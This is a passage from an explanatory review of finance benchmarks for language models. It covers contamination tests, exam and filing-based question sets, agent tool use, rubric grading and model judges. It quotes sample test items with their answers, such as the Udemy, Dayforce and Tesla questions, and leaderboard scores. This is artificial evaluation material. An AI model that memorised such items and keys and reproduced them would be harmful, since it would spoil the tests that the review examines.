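Fresh exams are useful because models may have seen older ones during training. In a test on MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions in 57 subjects, GPT-4 was asked to fill in a wrong answer option that had been hidden. It restored 57% of the missing options word for word, which suggests that many of the questions were in its training data.

*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* ran the test on finance using only questions whose options were numbers, formulas or phrases of up to five words, so that it was fair to require an exact match. It picked a wrong option at random, showed Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the question and the options before it, and asked them for the next option.

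The models did better on xFinBench and BizBench than on new questions. This is good evidence of a leak, but the comparison assumes that the old options are no easier to guess. If the first three options are 5%, 10% and 15%, for example, the fourth is easy to guess. One of three contamination tests in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing the probability a model assigns to a benchmark in its published order with the probability it assigns to shuffled orders. A model that wasn't trained on the file should not assign a higher probability to the published order. The test requires access to the model's probabilities, which developers of closed models often don't provide.

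The scoring rule can greatly change the result of a hidden-option test. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, gave 513 MMLU questions to six older models. On average, the models restored 14.2% of hidden options exactly, but 45.8% when getting half the words right counted as a match. The paper's headline figure is that 72.5% of questions showed signs of memorisation. That includes cases where a model filled in a single missing word of the question, which a fluent reader can often do from context.

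One of Reddy and Karmakar's results looks like a measurement error. DeepSeek-R1 restored no option exactly but got the highest partial score, 76.6%, which they interpret as a special kind of memory. Yet the same model answered only 29.2% of ordinary questions correctly in their tests, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. A program that misread the model's long answers would explain both results.

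Restoring an option shows that a model has seen a question, but not how much this raised its score. Reddy and Karmakar also tried to measure that effect by having GPT-4o reword 100 questions to describe things indirectly instead of naming them. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. Some of that drop may come from the rewording itself, since an indirect question can be harder even for someone who has never seen the original. Even so, a seven-point drop is far too small to suggest that a model scoring in the nineties doesn't know the material.

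### Questions of uncertain origin

*FINESSE-Bench* collects 3,993 questions from public websites, teaching materials and practice exams. Its eight sets include imitations of all three CFA levels, two certificates in technical analysis, problems on trading, and a Russian economics olympiad. The paper records the questions' origins only in part, acknowledges that some questions may have been in training data, and offers to remove disputed material.

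Their results can still be compared with scores on even older tests. Fin-R1, a small model specialised in finance, averaged 85.7% on three public sets of questions about company reports, but only 56.5% on the exam-style questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped much less, from 90.7% to 87.6%. The scores don't show whether Fin-R1 dropped more because it had trained on the public sets or because it is a weaker model and the exam-style questions are harder.

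The exam-style questions are at least better at distinguishing between models. In TAT-QA, one of the public sets, 46% of the questions were answered correctly by all 52 models tested, compared with fewer than 1% in the imitation of CFA Level III.

For CFinBench, Nie and colleagues tried to disguise questions that were already public. One question concerns a company whose articles require nine directors but which had only five on 25 April 2015. The correct answer was originally option A, that the company must call a shareholders' meeting by 25 June. The researchers swapped it with the wrong option furthest from it in the list, so the answer became D. GPT-4 then reworded the correct option to say that the meeting must take place within two months of 25 April. A model that had memorised the two-month deadline would still answer correctly, and arguably should, because company secretaries are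 expected to memorise it too.

Nie and colleagues also took some questions from the internal exams of Chinese companies' finance departments, which are hard to find online, and they keep the answers to the test questions unpublished. These measures probably do more than the rewording to keep models from having seen the answers in training. The best model reached only 60.2% in 2024, but models were much weaker then, so the low score is weak evidence that the rewording worked.

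Another remedy is to have models write new questions. The study that ran the hidden-option test on xFinBench and BizBench did this, generating 884 finance questions from two textbooks for about $231. Experts checked a random sample of 102 and found no wrong answers in the key. But Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the questions, Claude Opus 4.6 checked them, and those two models then scored highest. They may simply be the best models, or the questions may suit the models that made them. Licensing exams written by human examiners in Tokyo don't raise that doubt.

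### What a new paper changes

A new exam removes the advantage of having seen the questions, and its answers are up to date. Earlier Japanese benchmarks used exams from 2013 to 2023 and undated samples. Tax rules change often, so an answer that is correct under current law could be marked wrong on an old exam. Every prompt in *JFinBench* states which date's law applies.

This protection is temporary because the 2026 exam papers are public. Developers can train their next models on them, deliberately or not, so testing those models will require the 2027 papers. New papers at the same level also won't help much to rank the leading models, which already score 96% or more on everything except tax. The researchers suggest keeping only the hardest questions from future exams.

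Examiners also reuse topics and formats, so a model trained on ten years of past papers has practised for the 2026 one, much as human candidates do. The results therefore show that the best models can apply the syllabus to questions they haven't seen. Like the CFA results, they don't show how the models would handle a client who has missing receipts and isn't sure when she moved house.

The researchers warn that a high score is not a professional qualification and does not mean that models can replace licensed accountants. The benchmark covers only the first stage of the public accountant qualification and leaves out the practical test for the financial planner's certificate.

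## Questions about public company filings

Analysts usually have to find the facts that a licensing exam would state in the question. For a company listed on a stock exchange, many of these facts are in its filings, the reports it must publish for investors. Benchmarks built on filings fall between exams and business tasks, because the documents are real but the questions were written for a test. Their difficulty depends largely on how much of the search the model has to do. The earliest of these benchmarks give the model the right page, while the newest have it start with a search engine.

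### One page and a short program

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) hired eleven finance professionals to write *FinQA*, a set of 8,281 questions about the earnings reports of large US companies. They also recorded each calculation as a program of up to five steps, chosen from ten operations such as adding, dividing and averaging a table row. A model reads the page and writes its own program, which a computer runs to get the answer.

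One question is about Garmin, which makes navigation devices. It asks how the number of shares vested (those that employees had gained the full right to) changed from 2005 to 2006. The text of the report gives the total value of the vested shares as $9,413 in 2006 and $8,249 in 2005, presumably in thousands. A table gives the average value of an option as $20.01 and $9.48. The program has three steps:

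1. 9,413 ÷ 20.01 = 470.4
2. 8,249 ÷ 9.48 = 870.1
3. 470.4 − 870.1 = −399.7

The answer is therefore a fall of about 400,000 shares. This calculation may be inaccurate, because the table gives the value of options granted in each year, and Garmin had probably granted most of the options that vested in 2006 earlier, at different values. A model that reproduces the program has combined text and a table as the question requires, but it may not have counted Garmin's vested shares correctly.

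Chen and colleagues chose pages that suited the method, with no more than one table, at most 20 rows and no complicated layout. The text and table together average 688 tokens, and 59% of the programs have a single step. Two other finance professionals answered 91% of a sample correctly. The best system of 2021 scored 61%, or 70% when the researchers gave it the relevant rows and sentences.

#### The right number from the wrong step

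The researchers scored the program as well as the number, because a model can reach the right number by chance. In one example, a company had 762 non-vested shares in 2009 and 713 in 2010, with an average value of 42 in both years. The task was to find the percentage change in their total value. The reference program multiplies shares by value for each year and compares the totals, which gives −6.4%. The model calculated (713 − 762) ÷ 762, the percentage change in the number of shares. This is also −6.4%, but only because the average value stayed the same. If the average value had risen to 45 in 2010, the total value would have gone up by 0.3%, but the model's method would still have given −6.4%.

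This answer gets full marks if only the number is scored, but none if the program is scored. Giving it none can also be unfair, since someone who noticed that the two 42s cancel out would have a good reason to write the same short program. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that scoring the number tends to overestimate a model and that scoring the program rejects some valid solutions.

### Finding the page

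Islam, Kannappan and colleagues (2023) wrote the questions in *FinanceBench* about whole filings. The average document is 143 pages and about 117,000 tokens long, according to *AgenticRAG* (2026), which tests a search method on the benchmark. That is roughly 170 times the length of a FinQA input.

FinanceBench has 10,231 questions on 40 US companies. Most of them, 7,983, come from templates that the researchers filled with figures from financial statements, such as Boeing's cost of goods sold in 2022 ($63,078 million). Another 925 are 25 standard analyst questions repeated for each of 37 companies, such as whether the company had paid a dividend in the past year. Annotators with finance backgrounds wrote the other 1,323 for particular companies and reports. The researchers intended the questions to be straightforward and to set a minimum standard for models.

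They tested models on 150 questions, 50 of each kind, and checked all the answers by hand. An answer with the right number counted as wrong if its reasoning contradicted the evidence. The table shows how GPT-4-Turbo, a leading model at the time, did with different amounts of help.

| What GPT-4-Turbo had in 2023 | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question only | 9% | 3% | 88% |
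| A search tool covering all the filings | 19% | 13% | 68% |
| A search tool covering only the right filing | 50% | 11% | 39% |
| The filing itself, cut short if too long | 79% | 17% | 4% |
| The pages containing the evidence | 85% | 15% | 0% |

The paper's headline result, that GPT-4-Turbo failed on 81% of questions, comes from the second row. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* repeats the resulting 19% as the score of FinanceBench's best model, but the same model scored 79% when it was given the filing. The low score mostly reflects the search software of 2023, which chose passages by their similarity to the question.

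Even the 79% score depended on placing the filing before the question in the prompt, an order that would matter little to an analyst. With the question first, the score dropped to 25%, perhaps because the model lost track of the question over so many pages.

Some of the questions are very easy. *Enhancing Q&A with Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning and Iterative Reasoning* (2024) sorted the 141 public questions that still had usable source documents and found that 53 need only a single figure from the filing, while 47 need a complex calculation. A model could therefore score 80% overall and still do poorly on the questions that resemble analysis.

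Researchers still use the public sample. *Bad Genius* (2026), for example, uses it to compare ways of improving the software around GPT-5.4. But the 150 questions and their answers have been online since 2023, so a high score from a current model is weak evidence that the model can read a filing. According to Islam and colleagues' page about the benchmark, Patronus AI, the company behind it, offers licences for the full set.

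#### Newer scores on similar questions

The 2026 study that repeated the 19% figure has its own benchmark, Financial Touchstone, with 2,967 questions on 495 annual reports from 22 countries. Every company has the same six questions, on topics including revenue, cash flows and business segments. For each question, a search program picks five passages from the report, and all 20 models receive the same five.

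Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 88.4%, while human annotators scored 82.8%. The comparison favours the models because their scores exclude questions where the search program missed the necessary passages, while the annotators had to find everything themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 also graded most of the answers, including its own.

Search still matters as much as it did in 2023. Across all the models, accuracy was 77.9% when the five passages were sufficient and 12.0% when they weren't. If the passages leave out the page with the answer, using a better model helps little unless it can search again.

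Some of the remaining errors may lie in the answer key. Only two of the 20 models matched the reference answer to a question about Unilever's business segments in 2021. That answer lists five areas the company had picked for growth, such as prestige beauty and plant-based foods. Many models instead gave the three divisions Unilever used to report its results, which the study counts as a failure of understanding. But an analyst who asks for a company's segments usually wants the reporting divisions, so these models were arguably closer to professional usage than the key.

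### Searching with tools

Vals AI, a company that evaluates language models, built the Finance Agent benchmark to test models that search for information themselves. Experts from banks, hedge funds and private equity firms wrote its 537 questions, and a second expert checked each one (Bigeard, Krishnan and Wu, *Finance Agent Benchmark*, 2025). The tasks range from looking up a quarter's revenue to estimating how much Amazon could spend on acquisitions if it borrowed up to twice its annual earnings.

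The model has four tools. One searches the web through Google, and another searches EDGAR, the US regulator's database of company filings. A third saves the text of a web page, and the fourth retrieves parts of saved pages, so the model doesn't have to hold a whole filing in its context. The model decides which tools to use and when to stop. In the 2025 tests, the better models generally searched more, but GPT-4o Mini repeated the same failing tool call, and Llama 4 Maverick tried to extract information from documents that didn't exist.

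#### How the answers are scored

GPT-4o split each expert's answer into separate checks, which the researchers reviewed. A model judge applies these checks to the tested model's answer and also looks for contradictions with the expert's answer. An answer counts as correct only if it passes every check.

The researchers illustrate this with a question about how the gross profit per car sold by Carvana, an online used-car dealer, changed from 2019 to 2024. It rose from $2,852 to $7,196, or 20.3% a year. Three of the five checks cover these figures. The other two require reasons for the increase (greater efficiency and new products such as financing fees) because the expert happened to mention them, although the question didn't ask for reasons. A model that gave only the three correct figures would fail, even though GPT-4o was instructed not to check for more than the question asks.

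#### Scores and costs in November 2026

OpenAI's o3 scored highest on the original test, averaging 46.8% across nine equally weighted question types. Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* now covers version 2.1 of the benchmark. The table shows some of its results from 19 November 2026.

| Rank | Model | Accuracy | Cost per test | Time per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.47% | $4.83 | 3 min 28 s |
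| 2 | Gemini 4 Neon | 68.56% | $5.85 | 20 min 32 s |
| 3 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.85% | $8.91 | 33 min 0 s |
| 6 | Inkling 2 Small | 67.54% | $0.18 | 4 min 56 s |
| 18 | Muse Ember | 63.83% | $0.06 | 1 min 29 s |
| 24 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 61.49% | $2.29 | 34 min 59 s |
| 27 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 60.75% | $7.98 | 37 min 38 s |

The gap between 46.8% and 69.47% doesn't measure progress exactly, because the two scores come from different versions of the benchmark. The ranking of the top models is also uncertain. In 2025, the leading scores had a margin of error of about 2.2 points, and the top eight models on the new leaderboard are within 2.4 points of each other.

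The costs differ far more than the scores. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores two points below Claude Fable 5.2 and costs about one twenty-seventh as much. In 2025, higher accuracy generally cost more, with sharply diminishing returns above a dollar per question. On the new leaderboard, the most expensive of the top three models ranks third.

Human experts took 16.8 minutes per question in the original study, at a cost of $25.66. Claude Fable 5.2 is much faster and cheaper, but it answers only 69% of the questions correctly, and its cost of $4.83 doesn't include the time a person would need to find the errors. Bigeard and colleagues don't report how many questions experts would get right in 16.8 minutes, so the model's accuracy can't be compared with theirs.

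### Marking the working

The 928 questions in *BigFinanceBench* are harder, and graders mark the derivation as well as the answer. Rogo, a company with its own financial-research agent, created the benchmark. Fifty-two finance professionals, mostly current or former investment bankers and private equity investors, wrote the questions. Another twelve reviewed them, and a reviewer repeated each calculation.

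The authors also wrote the 15,656 rubric criteria. Each is a yes-or-no check on a single point, states the exact value and period, and has a weight from 1 to 10. A grader must be able to apply each criterion without reading the others. Authors were to include a step only if at least 95 of 100 finance experts would expect it in a perfect answer, though nobody tested whether experts would.

#### Credit for company, period, definition and calculation

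One question is whether the managers of Dayforce, a payroll-software company, reported too high a profit for 2024 if capitalised software counts as a real cost. A company capitalises software by recording the cost of writing it as an asset. It then charges part of that cost against profit each year, which is called amortisation.

The rubric has 30 criteria worth 91 points. Identifying the company's ticker symbol earns one point, choosing the right financial year earns two, and finding management's figure for adjusted operating profit, $410.5 million, earns four. Answers earn more points for showing how management calculated that figure, which starts with the official profit of $104.1 million and adds back $156.6 million of share-based pay, $120.0 million of amortisation and $29.8 million of other items.

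The hardest part is the definition. The model has to identify that the $120.0 million includes $70.7 million of amortisation on capitalised software, so the managers' profit includes no charge for that software. The reference answer then subtracts the $90.1 million that Dayforce spent on developing software, which leaves $320.4 million. "Capitalized software expense" could arguably also mean the $70.7 million, and subtracting that instead would give $339.8 million. The authors were supposed to exclude questions on which experts could legitimately reach different figures, but that is hard to guarantee in accounting.

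#### Sound work, wrong number

A shorter question is about Udemy, which sells online courses. It asks how fast the yearly subscription revenue of its business division would grow if all customers renewed at the rate of large customers and new customers added $25 million. The correct working earns 32 points:

- Current revenue is $527.20 million (1 point), and large customers' retention rate is 97% (3).
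- Retained revenue is current revenue times that rate (2), or $511.38 million (5).
- New customers bring $25 million (1), to be added to retained revenue (2), for a total of $536.38 million (5).
- The increase is $9.18 million (3), or 1.74% (10).

Here is how four invented attempts would score if a grader applied the criteria strictly.

| Attempt | Answer | Final answer | Rubric points |
|---|---|---|---|
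| Does everything correctly | 1.74% | Right | 32 |
| Misreads current revenue as $527.9 million | 1.74% | Right | 18 |
| Divides the increase by next year's revenue | 1.71% | Wrong | 22 |
| Uses the 93% retention rate for all customers | −2.26% | Wrong | 4 |

The second attempt gets the right percentage because its misreading is too small to change the rounded result, but its dollar forecasts are wrong. The third attempt is correct until the last division, and a colleague could fix that error in seconds. Grading only the final answer would pass the second attempt and fail the third, but the rubric gives the third more points.

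The fourth attempt shows a weakness in the rubric. Its arithmetic is correct, but it loses 28 of the 32 points for choosing the wrong retention rate, because the later criteria require exact values. A human examiner would often give credit for correct work that follows from an earlier mistake. Points labelled as calculation therefore depend heavily on finding the right inputs.

The results fit this explanation. Calculation makes up 63% of all rubric points, and models lost many of them. But when models got perfect marks for finding and defining the inputs, nine of the ten earned 84% to 88% of the calculation points. As on the Japanese licensing exams, arithmetic was seldom the main problem.

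#### A useful but lossy proxy

*BigFinanceBench* describes final-answer accuracy as a "useful but lossy proxy" for the quality of the working. Accuracy ranked the ten models in nearly the same order as the rubric did, with 41 of the 45 possible pairs in the same order on both measures. But accuracy gives no credit for partial success, which is why rubric scores were 16 points higher on average.

| Model (June 2026) | Rubric score | Final answers correct |
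|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.8% | 44.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.5% | 38.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.7% | 34.9% |

The choice of measure can change which model ranks higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost nine points higher than Gemini 3 Flash on final answers, but Flash scored higher on the rubric. One possible reason is that graders could only give credit for steps they could see, so a model that showed less of its working would lose points even when its answer was right. This is partly fair in finance, because a reviewer can't approve a number without knowing where it came from.

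The study averages marks from two graders, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their marks agreed almost perfectly on final answers but less well on the rubric. Claude gave GPT-5.5 about five points more than Gemini did, enough to move it from third place to first. Because the order depends on the grader, the top models are best treated as tied.

The scores are also low because the set includes only questions that Rogo's agent and at least one of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini had failed on. A score of 44% on this set doesn't mean that a model would get 56% of an analyst's ordinary questions wrong. The models in the table have successors, which may well do better.

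### Have the models already read the filings?

Anyone can check the answers to questions based on public filings. A reader who doubts the figure for Boeing's costs can look it up, and reviewers can trace errors in an answer key to a page. During its checks, the Financial Touchstone study corrected 67 incomplete reference answers and 15 that contained claims the reports didn't support.

The filings are public, though, so developers have probably trained their models on many of them. This is less serious than training on the test itself, since a filing contains the facts but usually not the question or the finished calculation. But a model that has memorized Boeing's accounts can skip the search the question is meant to test. GPT-4-Turbo's score of 9% without any documents suggests that memorization was little help in 2023, although the model declined to answer most questions and may have memorized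 more than its score shows.

One defence, as with the Japanese exams, is to use recent material. The Finance Agent experts concentrated on documents from 2024 onwards, but these are no longer recent enough to offer that protection. Keeping the questions private protects a benchmark for longer. Vals AI withheld 337 of the original 537 questions, and Rogo has released only 50 of its 928.

#### Checks by company name and year

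Sugiura, Ishida and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of memorisation in *EDINET-Bench*, a set of tasks based on ten years of Japanese annual reports. The model must judge whether a report is fraudulent, whether profit will rise the following year, or which industry the company belongs to. The fraud labels come from corrections that companies later filed. A model that had memorised a scandal could therefore flag the original report without noticing anything wrong in the accounts.

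The researchers first gave seven models the financial tables from the fraud test, without company names, and asked which company each set belonged to. No model got more than 5% right. They then compared fraud-detection scores by year, since models that had memorised the reports should do better on older ones. They found no such pattern.

Both checks are reassuring but limited. Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected fraud best when it also had the text of the report, but the name test didn't include that text, which could reveal the company much more easily than a balance sheet. The comparison by year divides 224 reports among about ten years, so it could miss a modest effect of memory. Sugiura and colleagues say that they can't rule out contamination, and that doing so would require reports published after a model's training cutoff.

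The low scores are another reason to doubt that memory helped much. The researchers measured how often a model rated a fraudulent report as more suspicious than an honest one, where guessing gives 0.5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.73. A random forest, a much older statistical method, scored 0.75 after the researchers trained it on labelled examples. More than half of the test reports were fraudulent. Fraud is far rarer in real life, so a detector this weak would raise mostly false alarms if auditors used it. Newer models have replaced those in the study.

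#### Private until publication

The Financial Touchstone study kept its questions and reference answers private until release, but the companies had already published the underlying figures in their reports.

The study offers three further checks on whether models were answering from memory. Accuracy collapsed when the search program missed the necessary passages, which suggests they weren't. This evidence is limited, because models were supposed to answer only from the retrieved passages, and one that followed this rule would fail even if it remembered the figure. The ranking of models was broadly the same for US and foreign reports. Accuracy was slightly higher for 2023 reports than for 2021 ones, whereas memorising older reports would produce the opposite.

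The data is now public, so the policy can't protect the next round of tests.

### What analysts have besides filings

Analysts also work with information that isn't public. *BigFinanceBench* lists among its limitations that models can't access proprietary databases, contact clients or ask for clarification while they work. Most questions concern US-listed companies and English-language sources, so the results provide little evidence about how models perform on private companies or foreign markets. The paper also warns that rankings could change in a live working environment.

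Because the model can't ask for clarification, the question writers had to state every non-obvious assumption, along with the date, units and rounding. Making each question precise enough to have one correct answer meant doing some of the analyst's work in advance. The Udemy question, for example, specifies which customers' retention rate to use and how much revenue new customers bring. A manager would more likely ask how fast the business might grow next year, leaving the analyst to choose those assumptions or ask about them.

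Islam and colleagues describe a similar gap in FinanceBench. Its questions stand alone, while analysts often ask a series of questions, each prompted by the last answer. The answers in all these benchmarks are also short. In *BigFinanceBench*, 70% of the reference answers are 20 characters or fewer, whereas a banker may have to produce a spreadsheet that colleagues can edit and reuse.

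## Questions taken from users of a stock-market app

Both versions of BizFinBench, the benchmark with the question about Baidu's share price, draw on queries from users of iwencai, a Chinese stock-market app for private investors and professionals. Unlike the experts who wrote test questions about company filings, these users want to know the answers. Their queries go through many changes before they reach a model, and one about Tesla shows most of the steps.

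### How "Why did Tesla stock soar?" became a test item

Lu and colleagues collected a large set of queries from the app. Finance experts studied what users ask and defined nine categories, which cover more than 90% of the app's queries. GPT-4o then removed noisy, incomplete and invalid queries and sorted the rest into these categories. The Tesla question belongs to a category about finding the causes of unusual price moves.

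The user's query about Tesla didn't include a date, and the company's shares have soared many times. The app had recorded when the user sent it, so a program could add the date. In the paper's version, the model must identify the news items that made Tesla's shares jump on 15 November 2023.

The researchers then added context from internal databases and outside sources, along with distractors, which are plausible but misleading items. A distractor may concern another company, point in the opposite direction from the share price, or come from the wrong time. The Tesla question has four news items:

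1. A Chinese manufacturer describes its capacity for making a new type of solar cell.
2. Tesla confirms that an event for the first Cybertruck deliveries will take place on 30 November.
3. A broker recommends shares in companies that make the new solar cells.
4. US inflation slows to 3.2%, and analysts think interest rates may have peaked.

The correct answer is items 2 and 4. A model such as GPT-4o drafted an answer to each question, and three experts, each with over five years' experience, reviewed it independently. A question entered the benchmark only when all three agreed on the answer, the context and the category. If they disagreed, they revised it until they agreed.

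The user asked an open question, but the model only has to choose from a list. Once it has discarded the two items about solar cells, the only possible answers are item 2, item 4 or both. The hard part is knowing that lower inflation can lift a carmaker's shares. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, scored 77.4% on this category in 2025, less than ten points behind the best model.

The printed prompt includes a worked example about Tesla, with the answer. The model must explain why shares in Faraday Future, another electric-car company, jumped on 20 May 2024. One of the two correct items is the 14 May announcement of US tariffs on Chinese electric cars. But according to the same item, the shares rose 367% on the day of the announcement, so it is debatable whether the tariffs also explain a rise six days later, and agreement among three experts doesn't verify that they do.

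#### Questions that no user asked

Lu and colleagues had GPT-4o write more questions for categories with too few real queries. They don't report how many it wrote, so the share of questions that came from users is unknown. They have more than 100,000 questions in total and released 6,781 in the first version.

The benchmark's very short knowledge questions come with no market data. A model judge grades the answers, with accuracy counting for 40% of the mark, completeness for 30%, depth for 20% and clarity for 10%. A fluent answer can therefore score fairly well even if it contains mistakes. Every model scored between 73.8 and 91.4 on these questions. Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 81.6, but only 15.9 on financial calculations.

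The tool-use category also leaves out part of real tool use. In one example, a user asks whether a company's shareholders have changed. The model must choose a tool for looking up company information and fill in the stock name and time range, but it never runs the tool, and the prompt allows it to assume what the tool would return. This tests whether a model can plan a search, but not whether it can cope when the search returns nothing, as a real assistant must.

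### Grading an answer against a corrected copy

Three of the nine categories have open-ended answers, and Lu and colleagues developed a method called IteraJudge for grading them. A model judge often has no good reference to compare an answer with, so IteraJudge creates one by having a language model correct the answer, one quality at a time. The judge then compares the original with the corrected version.

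The correction step is:

yₖ = Refine(yₖ₋₁ ‖ P(eₖ, q)), starting from y₀ = y

Here q is the question, y is the original answer, and eₖ is the quality to improve in step k. P(eₖ, q) is the instruction for improving it, and ‖ means that the program joins the two texts into one prompt. After n steps, the fully corrected copy is yₙ. The judge then gives the score:

score(y) = Judge(q, y, yₙ, E)

E is the full list of qualities. Suppose a share fell 3% on Monday and 1% on Tuesday, but a model writes that it fell 2% on Monday and is trending upwards. A step for data consistency would change 2% to 3%, and a step for trend accuracy would change "upwards" to "downwards". The judge receives both corrections and can mark the original down for each. But if the correcting model makes a mistake, the judge may mark down a correct answer.

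To test the method, the researchers had experts score answers from one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and calculated the rank correlation between the experts' scores and those of four judges.

| Judge | Data description, plain judge | Data description, IteraJudge | Tool use, plain judge | Tool use, IteraJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
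| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

IteraJudge improved the correlation in all eight comparisons. The largest gain was 38%, from 0.31 to 0.43, although the paper's text gives the maximum as 17%. But the best correlation for data description is only 0.57, so the judge and the experts often disagree about which of two answers is better.

The evidence for tool use may also be very thin. Before rounding, all eight correlations are multiples of 1/60, as they would be if the judges had ranked only nine items. In a ranking of nine, swapping two adjacent items in an otherwise perfect order lowers the correlation by 1/60. DeepSeek-V3's improvement from 0.75 to 0.78 would then be equivalent to correcting two such swaps.

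### The scores of 2025

The table gives the best score in each category in 2025. Newer models have replaced all of the ones listed.

| Category | Grading | Best score | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing financial data | Model judge | 98.8 | GPT-4o |
| Financial knowledge | Model judge | 91.4 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Choosing tools | Model judge | 89.2 | o3 |
| Explaining price moves | Exact match | 86.9 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
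| Reasoning about time | Exact match | 76.2 | GPT-4o |
| Finding names and dates in news | Exact match | 71.5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Calculation | Exact match | 64.0 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Predicting whether a share rises or falls | Exact match | 62.2 | Llama 3.1 70B |
| Recognising a user's emotions | Exact match | 47.7 | o4-mini |

OpenAI's o3 had the highest average, at 73.9. The three categories graded by a model judge have the three highest scores, so some of the difference between categories probably comes from the grading. One wrong figure still leaves a description with partial credit from the judge, but it reduces a calculation's score to zero.

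Emotion recognition is also hard because the correct answer can be debatable. In one example, a user asks whether the recent trading in a textile company's shares could be the start of a large rise. Of the six emotions offered, the correct answer is both optimism and excitement. A model that chose only optimism would not match it, even though the user might have described himself that way.

Most models scored between 50% and 57% when predicting whether a share would rise or fall, where random guessing would score about 50%. Llama 3.1 70B did better, but it scored only 16.3% on explaining price moves. Its better result on predictions may be due to luck, or to predicting rises more often in a rising market, and neither would be a reason to rely on its investment advice.

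#### An output limit of 1,024 tokens

Lu and colleagues limited every response to 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words. Models had to write their reasoning before their answer, in a machine-readable format. A model that reasoned at length could therefore run out of space before answering, leaving the program with nothing to grade.

The limit should have lowered the scores of reasoning models most. QwQ-32B, for example, scored only 30.3 on finding names and dates, compared with 68.4 for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model of the same size without reasoning training. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B scored 17.0 on reasoning about time. But DeepSeek-R1 itself came first in three categories, so the limit can't have affected all reasoning models equally. Perhaps it didn't count the hidden reasoning of some models, though Lu and colleagues don't specify whether it did.

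Other odd scores suggest formatting problems. Llama 3.1 8B scored 73.1 on explaining price moves, 57 points more than the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. Xuanyuan3-70B, a model trained for finance, scored 12.1 on the same category and 86.5 on knowledge. The larger Llama model is unlikely to understand news so much worse than the smaller one. The researchers call their accuracy figures an approximate lower bound because the program sometimes failed to find an answer. For these models, the loss could be far greater than the 2% the researchers attribute to mismatched formats.

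### Version 2

The second version, by Guo and colleagues, has 28,860 questions on the Chinese and US stock markets. Eight tasks are offline, with fixed questions and answers, and two use live market data. The inputs are much longer than in the first version. A question about the cause of a price move averages 8,679 tokens, up from 939, and a comparison of company reports averages almost 20,000.

The distractors are also harder to spot. In a question about a rise in the shares of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, one news item is about another company, BitMine, buying the cryptocurrency ether. Several references to BitMine have been replaced with Mobileye's name, so a model can't rule the item out just by checking whether it mentions Mobileye. This tests careful reading, but an app user would be unlikely to come across such an article.

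The review had three stages:

1. An algorithm grouped similar queries into tasks. The researchers removed personal and sensitive company data and checked that the material complied with financial regulations.
2. Ten front-line employees, each with more than five years' experience, went through the questions one by one. They removed duplicates and invalid questions but kept some of the typing errors and irrelevant details that real queries contain.
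3. Six senior experts from three teams, each with over a decade of experience, cross-checked the results in three groups.

If the ten employees divided the final set equally, each checked nearly 2,900 questions, not counting those they removed.

### GPT-5 against two experts

GPT-5 scored 61.5%, below the 84.8% that Guo and colleagues call the "practical business requirement". That requirement is the average score of two financial experts who had not helped to build the benchmark. They presumably answered only a sample of the benchmark's almost 29,000 questions.

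The table gives the task scores from the first release, in January 2026, which has the same two averages.

| Task | GPT-5 | Best model | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining price moves | 54.2 | 64.8 (Gemini 3) | 92.6 |
| Matching statements to conversations | 90.8 | 90.8 (GPT-5) | 98.0 |
| Finding errors in descriptions of data | 68.3 | 69.7 (Gemini 3) | 94.5 |
| Calculation | 89.2 | 89.2 (GPT-5) | 100 |
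| Putting events in order | 62.0 | 69.5 (Gemini 3) | 91.7 |
| Calculating "what if" results | 83.9 | 83.9 (GPT-5) | 100 |
| Estimating a user's panic | 18.8 | 23.5 (DeepSeek-V3.2) | 57.9 |
| Ranking companies by their reports | 54.1 | 54.1 (GPT-5) | 96.0 |
| Predicting closing prices | 32.1 | 36.9 (Qwen3-235B) | 32.3 |

A business would be unlikely to set 84.8% as its requirement, because it would want ratios to be right almost every time and couldn't require anyone to predict tomorrow's closing price. The experts reached only 32.3% on price prediction, about the same as GPT-5, and three models beat them. Without price prediction and panic scores, the experts averaged 96.1% on the other seven tasks and GPT-5 averaged 71.8%, so the gap between them is real and slightly larger than in the headline scores.

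The closing-price task counts a prediction as correct if the actual price falls within 1% of it. A model that always predicted that tomorrow's price would equal today's would be correct whenever the share moved by less than about 1%. A score of around a third may therefore require little or no skill.

In the panic task, the model reads about a user's holdings, trades and questions and estimates how panicked the user is on a scale from 0 to 100. It also gives a range, which may extend at most 10% either side of the estimate. An estimate of 80 allows a range from 72 to 88, but an estimate of 25 allows only 22.5 to 27.5, so the range must be narrower for calm users than for panicked ones. In one example, the correct answer is 25.7, though it is hard to see how anyone could know a person's state of mind to a decimal place. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, did better than GPT-5 on this task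 and worse on every other task. HiThink Research, the benchmark's developer, shares the data on a page where a user has asked whether the answers for this task are correct.

#### Debatable answers

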